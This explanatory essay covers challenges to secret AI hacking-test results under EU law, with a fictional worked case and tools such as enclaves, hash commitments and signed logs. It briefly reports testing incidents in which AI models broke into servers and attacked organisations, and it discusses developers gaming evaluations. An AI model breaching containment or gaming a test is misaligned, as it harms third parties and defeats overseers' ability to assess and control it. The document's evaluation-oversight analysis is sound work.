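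*Kadi II* concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The court held that such a decision needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis", and that the authorities must prove their reasons when someone contests them. The authorities could withhold some evidence from the judges, but the judges would then decide on the evidence they had. The court found the allegation that Kadi had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists too vague, because it did not identify the firms or the extremists or give any dates. It found the other allegations specific enough to answer but unsupported by evidence, and Kadi won.

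Both cases applied the Charter's right to an effective remedy, which also binds the Commission, although neither involved a company or a technical test. Under *Kadi II*, a finding that a model "can assist cyberattacks" would probably be too vague if it did not identify the version or the kind of attack. The Commission would also take a risk if it withheld the test items even from the judges, who would then have only a percentage and no way to check it.

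*ZZ* is less helpful to a developer. The Commission could comply with the ruling by disclosing the version, the types of task, the results for each type and the threshold. A wrong answer key would remain hidden, because it is a fault in the evidence and the ruling guarantees disclosure of only the essence of the grounds. The developer therefore needs to obtain access for its outside experts during the Commission's proceedings.

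### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In October, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents during internal testing, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the questions the first enforcement test of the rules.

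As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The AI rules do not require the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings, so it could open them against a less prominent developer without the public knowing.

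These cases may not settle who can read secret test items, because the main evidence would probably be the companies' own records of the incidents. The companies could also argue that the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The first dispute over a secret test is more likely to come from an evaluation that the AI Office runs itself.

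## A worked challenge to a secret AI test result

An outside expert who reads a secret test may find errors that raised the score, errors that lowered it, or both. In the following fictional case, the expert's findings depend heavily on which items they read.

An agency runs an AI model on 400 secret hacking tasks. The agency's rules block the release of any model that solves more than 8% of the tasks. The model solves 40, or 10%, and the agency issues an adverse finding. The developer knows the score and the limit but has not seen the tasks, the scoring script or the transcripts. The agency has kept all three and an exact copy of the model.

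### The margin of error

Without seeing anything secret, the developer can object that the model may have exceeded the 8% limit by chance. A score of 10% on 400 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%, which includes the limit. A model that could solve exactly 8% of all such tasks would still solve 40 or more out of 400 about 9% of the time, because the agency might happen to choose tasks that suit the model.

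Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the limit means. If it applies to the score on these 400 tasks, the model exceeds it and the interval is irrelevant. If it applies to the model's general ability to hack, the agency has some evidence that the model exceeds it, but less than scientists usually demand. An agency could reasonably act on weaker evidence when the danger is serious. Before it sees the score, it should decide how much uncertainty it will accept.

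### The solved tasks

The developer's outside expert gets access under a protective order and reads the 40 tasks scored as solved, along with their transcripts. In 12 of them, the scoring script gave the model credit for something other than the intended break-in.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives a simple example of this kind of error. A script that marks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" will accept an answer saying that the capital is Madrid and not Paris. It will make the same mistake every time, so consistent results don't show that the script is right. Similarly, a script marking a hacking test might look for a file name that the model could have copied from its instructions.

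If the agency discards the 12 flawed tasks, the model's score is 28 of 388, or 7.2%. If the agency keeps them and counts them as failures, the score is 28 of 400, or 7.0%. It makes sense to discard a task that is broken for every model, and to count it as a failure when the task is sound and only the mark is wrong. Both scores here are below the limit, but the choice could change the outcome in a closer case, so the agency should set a rule in advance.

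The corrected score's 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 9.8%, so the developer has removed the basis for the finding but has not shown that the model's real ability is below the limit.

### The unsolved tasks

The expert's correction is biased even if every criticism is right, because the expert checked only the tasks marked as solved. Correcting errors among those tasks can only lower the score. Any errors that lowered the original score would be among the 360 tasks marked as unsolved. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, and the script may have rejected correct solutions to others.

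Such errors can be common. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts, the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 attempts on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others, so these figures don't establish the rate for a hacking test.

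But even a low rate would change the result here. If the script wrongly rejected four of the 360 tasks it marked unsolved, the model really solved 32 of 388, or 8.2%. Four in 360 is about a tenth of the rate at which Dong and colleagues found valid results rejected.

Suppose the expert goes on to read every unsolved task. Thirty turn out to be impossible, and in six more the model found a correct solution that the script did not recognise. The agency discards the 30 and gives credit for the six:

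| Tasks the expert checks | Solved | Tasks counted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 400 | 10.0% |
| Solved tasks only | 28 | 388 | 7.2% |
| All tasks | 34 | 358 | 9.5% |

The model is over the limit again.

Audits that cover only failures have the opposite bias. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could not detect undeserved successes. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that flaws in a data-engineering benchmark made AI agents look weaker than they were. But its auditors worked from the tasks that one agent had failed, so they were unlikely to find flaws that helped that agent.

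The developer wants a low score on a hacking test, so its expert has little reason to look for valid solutions that were wrongly rejected, just as banks had no reason to tell the Federal Reserve that it had underestimated their losses. The agency needs its own expert to review the unsolved tasks, or the two sides can appoint one jointly. The expert could also judge whether each task is sound before learning whether the model solved it.

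A written standard helps separate a flawed task from a model's own mistake. The standard in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) is whether a competent developer who read only the instructions could reliably pass. If the instructions were clear and the model ignored them, the task is sound. For a test of dangerous abilities, the expert should also ask whether someone without the skill could pass.

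Experts can apply such standards fairly consistently. Several reviewers of the data-engineering benchmark independently judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault for each of 50 errors. Their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed less on the exact type of fault, and ambiguous instructions were particularly hard to classify.

### What a sample reveals

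Reading 400 hacking tasks and their transcripts could take weeks, so the agency may offer the expert a random sample instead. Suppose 10% of the tasks, or 40, are flawed. This rate is realistic, since *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects, confirmed by the benchmark's creators, in a set of 102 science tasks.

The chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one flawed task is one minus the share of all possible samples that contain only sound ones:

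1 − C(360, 30)/C(400, 30) ≈ 96%

Here C(400, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 tasks from 400. A small sample is therefore a good way to find out whether a test has widespread problems.

Checking a sample of 30 tasks is a poor way to correct the score. An expert who finds three flawed tasks in the sample can conclude only that between 2% and 27% of all the test's tasks are probably flawed. Finding none would not show that the test has no flawed tasks, since a test with 36 of them would produce a sample with none about 5% of the time.

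A random sample of 30 would also include only about three of the 40 tasks the model solved. It would miss all 12 wrongly credited tasks 39% of the time. The expert should therefore read all 40 solved tasks and take a random sample of the unsolved ones.

Even that can miss rare but important errors. If the script wrongly rejected only four of the 360 unsolved tasks, the expert would have to read about 190 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

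The agency can find some of these errors without anyone reading the tasks, by running its own reference solution to each task through the scoring script. If the script rejects the reference solution, there is an error. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this as a common fault and also recommends being suspicious when a model fails a task in every one of many attempts. Repeated failure is a less useful sign here, because a model near an 8% limit will fail most tasks every time anyway.

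### What a retest adds

A retest on new tasks, which the medical examiners offered instead of showing their evidence, deals with luck. If the model scores 10% again, the strength of the evidence depends on how many new tasks there are:

| New tasks | 95% interval for a score of 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 4–16% |
| 400 | 7–13% |
| 1,600 | 8.5–11.5% |
| 4,000 | 9.1–10.9% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. If the score were 10%, the test would need about 870 tasks for the interval to exclude the 8% limit. A score of 7.2% is closer to the limit, so the test would need more than 4,000. Few agencies could build that many realistic hacking tasks, so a retest may not resolve a close case.

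The two sides can combine the results of both tests if they agreed to do so beforehand and the tasks are equally hard. For example, if the model solves 30 of 400 new tasks after solving 28 of 388 in the first test, its combined success rate is 7.4%, with an interval of about 5.5% to 9.2%.

Running the old tasks again is cheaper, but it shows only how much the model's results vary between attempts, not whether the tasks happened to suit it. Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator can reduce this variation without repeated runs if the developer reveals the model's probability for each possible next word. This method is easier to use on questions with short answers than on hacking tasks that take hundreds of steps.

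The agency should repair any faults in the scoring script before testing the model on new tasks. If it reuses a faulty script, a model that solves 7% of tasks may score 10% again. With 4,000 new tasks, the agency would get an interval of 9.1% to 10.9% and be much more confident in the wrong number.

A retest also takes time and continued access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can run more tests are less likely to overestimate a model's dangerous abilities. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

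### The same challenge under four procedures

If the agency discards wrongly credited tasks, the developer's side needs to find nine of the 12 to bring the score below 8%. Finding eight would leave it at 8.2%. The table gives a rough estimate of what each procedure would reveal.

| Error | Judge alone | Special advocate | Cleared counsel without an expert | Outside counsel with an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
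| Limit inside the margin of error | Yes, if the developer argues it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong version or settings | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| Total that does not match the recorded results | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| Undeserved credit on 12 solved tasks | Perhaps none | A few | Some | Most |
| Correct solutions rejected | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Most, if the expert reads the unsolved tasks |

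**A judge reviewing the result alone** would see a score of 10%, a limit of 8% and the agency's explanation of how it ran the test. The judge could ask whether anyone had checked the scoring script, but would find it hard to assess the answer. The finding would probably stand unless the developer's open argument about the margin of error succeeded.

A special advocate could meet the developer's engineers before reading the tasks. If the engineers mentioned that the model often repeats its instructions, the advocate might look for tasks in which the script gave credit for repeated text. Four such tasks would lower the score only to 9.1%, but four errors in 40 solved tasks would be a strong reason to ask the court for a technical expert.

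**Cleared counsel** could keep talking to the engineers after reading the tasks, as far as the security rules allow. That should help counsel understand strange passages in the transcripts and find more of the errors. Without the skill to run the script, though, counsel might easily find fewer than nine.

**Outside counsel with an expert** would probably find most of the 12. The expert could also prove the fault by showing that the script gives credit to a nonsense answer containing the right file name. Defence experts did the same kind of work on breathalyser and DNA software. However, the agency would have to trust more people with the tasks, and even careful law firms occasionally send a confidential document to the wrong place.

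The last procedure is the most accurate, but in this case the finding stands even after a full review, which puts the score at 9.5%. The developer might have done better with an expert who read only the solved tasks, so the agency should not agree to that arrangement.

### Where the developer's engineers are needed

An outside expert can recognise an impossible task or a faulty script without help, but may need the developer's engineers to explain how the model behaves. For example, the expert may need to know whether it tends to stop early when a tool returns an error, or which settings it needs for long tasks.

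Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after reading an outside evaluator's report, that they could have helped the evaluator find more concerning behaviour if they had known its methods. They also argue that evaluators could get many of the benefits by receiving more information about the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. That is reasonable for a routine test, but in a dispute with a 21-day deadline, the expert does not have time to rediscover much.

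The expert can avoid hinting at what a task contains by asking about many things at once. If one task depends on how the model formats a date, the expert can ask how it formats dates, times, file paths and network addresses.

The engineers also control the training data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a graphics language called TikZ. The drawing is less impressive given that the training data may have contained many TikZ drawings of animals. Similarly, a model's score on a hacking task overstates its skill if the solution was in its training data and the model solved the task for that reason, though the model may be just as dangerous if attackers need that particular solution. Somebody has to search the data for the task to check this, but sending the task to the engineers would reveal it. The developer could instead give the expert a search tool that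 does not record the searches.

### Mutual privacy

The training-data search is an example of what Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem, in which the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private.

Developers want to protect their models' weights, designs, training methods and safeguards. Evaluators may want to inspect some of these, and they often need a version without safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. They also need to know that the version they test is the one the public will use, since a developer could submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one.

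Evaluators want to protect their questions and sometimes their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare the concern about methods with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests from details such as the steering wheel's position and changed how their engines ran.

They thought developers might have no explicit need to see an evaluator's questions, and might want to see them mainly to check that the evaluator was staying within agreed limits. A dispute creates that need. In the fictional case, the developer's whole challenge depends on what the tasks contain and how the script marks them.

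One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. A jointly appointed expert could do much of this work. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers may be reluctant to give up control and that someone must make sure the intermediary is unbiased.

Technical tools can reduce how much each side has to trust the other by showing that an agency ran and scored a test as it said it did. None of them would have revealed the 12 wrongly credited tasks, because they can't distinguish a sound task from a flawed one.

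### Hash commitments

If the agency noticed its mistakes after the developer objected and quietly corrected the 12 tasks before the expert arrived, the expert would find nothing wrong. The agency can use a hash function to show that it has not changed the tasks. A hash function turns a file into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file.

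The agency publishes a fingerprint of each task and of the scoring script before the test. When the expert later reads a task, they compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one. The agency should add a random number, called a salt, to each task before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, a developer could guess a short question and check the guess against the published fingerprint.

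*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses this method to prove that researchers made their predictions before a certain date. Each prediction has its own salt, so the researchers can reveal one without revealing the rest. According to the paper, sealing "proves that a list existed at a date, not that it is right".

A commitment can also stop an agency from choosing which tasks the expert sees. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a system that works as follows:

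1. The agency sends a signed list of fingerprints to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
2. A public network produces a new random number every three seconds. A number that does not yet exist when the agency submits its list determines which tasks it must reveal.
3. The agency reveals those tasks, and the reader checks them against the list. If the agency fails to produce one, it fails the audit.

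Without a safeguard, the agency could submit the same tasks repeatedly and keep the most flattering sample. If ten of 1,000 tasks are flawed, a sample of 100 has a 35% chance of containing none of them, but the chance of getting at least one clean sample in five attempts is 88%. The system prevents this by allowing only one list under each agreed name, which works if at least one of the required servers follows the rules.

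Committing to test items takes very little time or storage. Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, using 67 bytes for each. They built the system to reveal samples publicly, but an agency could show the chosen tasks only to the expert. The system cannot show that the list of tasks is complete, so an agency could leave out tasks that it didn't want anyone to examine.

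*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can publish a commitment to a private model during an audit so that it cannot switch models afterwards. In the fictional case, such a commitment would let the agency confirm that the retest used the original version. The developer should make the commitment before anyone on its side learns what is in the test.

### Sealed computing environments

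A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the software inside. The developer can put its model in the enclave, and the evaluator can add its questions, without either seeing what the other supplied.

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried running a test in a secure enclave in 2024. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the test took less than two hours to run once everything was in the enclave. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Anthropic could also read the evaluation code.

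A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models, in an enclave. AVERI, an AI-auditing institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

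*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing overhead at under 5%, citing an earlier analysis by the chipmaker Nvidia. The paper found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. Each side has to approve the other's code before it runs, because a program inside the enclave could otherwise copy secrets out. A company can hide sensitive parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data elsewhere.

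The trial did not fully meet this standard. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI accepted the risk. Google's services also signed and checked the certificate. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer work together against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. An agency investigating Google would probably want to use another company's cloud.

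The enclave had a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Such hardware constraints can affect a test result. In an earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics chip. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on ordinary hardware, partly because of the compression. A developer could fairly object to a finding based on a compressed version, and so could an agency if compression lowered a dangerous model's score below the limit.

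The prototype was also slow and expensive:

| | Enclave without a graphics chip | Ordinary graphics chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 400 tasks at 50,000 tokens each | $1,160 | $24 |
| Time for those tasks | 126 days | 28 hours |

The last two rows apply the prototype's speed and price to the fictional test. Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a graphics chip. The enclave itself roughly doubled the price compared with running on the same kind of processor without one. Later enclaves with graphics chips, such as the one in the Google trial, avoid most of the extra cost.

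Shutting down an enclave can also destroy evidence. In the design by Trask and colleagues, the parties shut the enclave down after the evaluator receives summary results. If nobody has saved the transcripts, an expert cannot find out why the script gave credit on 12 tasks. AVERI avoided this in the Google trial by decrypting the outputs and having its staff assess them.

### Cryptographic proofs of scoring

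A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *Hermes Seal* (2026) applies this to self-driving vehicles. A vehicle's computer can prove that its image-recognition system passed a test without revealing the system's individual predictions. The proof includes a fingerprint of the test images and the required pass marks, so the verifier knows which test the system passed.

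An agency could similarly prove that its committed script, applied to the model's answers, produced 40 successes out of 400. This would rule out invented marks and arithmetic errors. But if the script accepts a copied file name as a successful break-in, the score will be wrong even though the proof correctly shows that the script gave credit. The agency could rule out arithmetic errors more easily by giving the developer a numbered list of results.

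Proving that a particular model produced the answers is much harder. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one existing method took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a small model by current standards. A proof for 16 tokens took 526 seconds with the largest version of GPT-2 tested in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), whereas a single hacking transcript can contain thousands of tokens.

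*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster method that commits to the whole calculation and reveals only part of it for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying took about 12, but the proof was roughly 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the slower method. The faster method also reveals some of the model's weights, which a developer might not accept.

Bucknall and colleagues also point out that two earlier proposals for private audits with zero-knowledge proofs let the developer see the whole audit, so the proposals protect the model but not the test.

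### Signed run logs

A signed log is simpler than a proof and probably more useful in a dispute. For each task, the evaluator records the time, the model version, the settings, the script version and fingerprints of the instructions and the answer. It then adds a digital signature so that anyone can detect later changes. The developer can use the log to check for a wrong version or a timeout without seeing the task.

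The evaluator could still record false information before signing it. An enclave makes this harder because its hardware can sign a record of the software that actually ran. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, a certificate in a public log links the fingerprints of the model, test code and questions to the final score.

Such records also help with checks long after the event. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that companies offering private access to AI models can keep public logs of their certificates and code changes, so an auditor can find out what ran on a particular day. But Miller describes an investigation in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. A marketplace for AI services then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based services.

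An agency could trace leaks the same way, by putting a different fake password in each reader's copy of a task. If someone later tries one of the passwords, the agency will know which copy to investigate.

The log does not need to contain secret text, so the agency can give it to the developer with the finding. The full transcripts are more sensitive, so before the test the agency and the developer should agree on who will store an encrypted copy and who can order its release to an expert.
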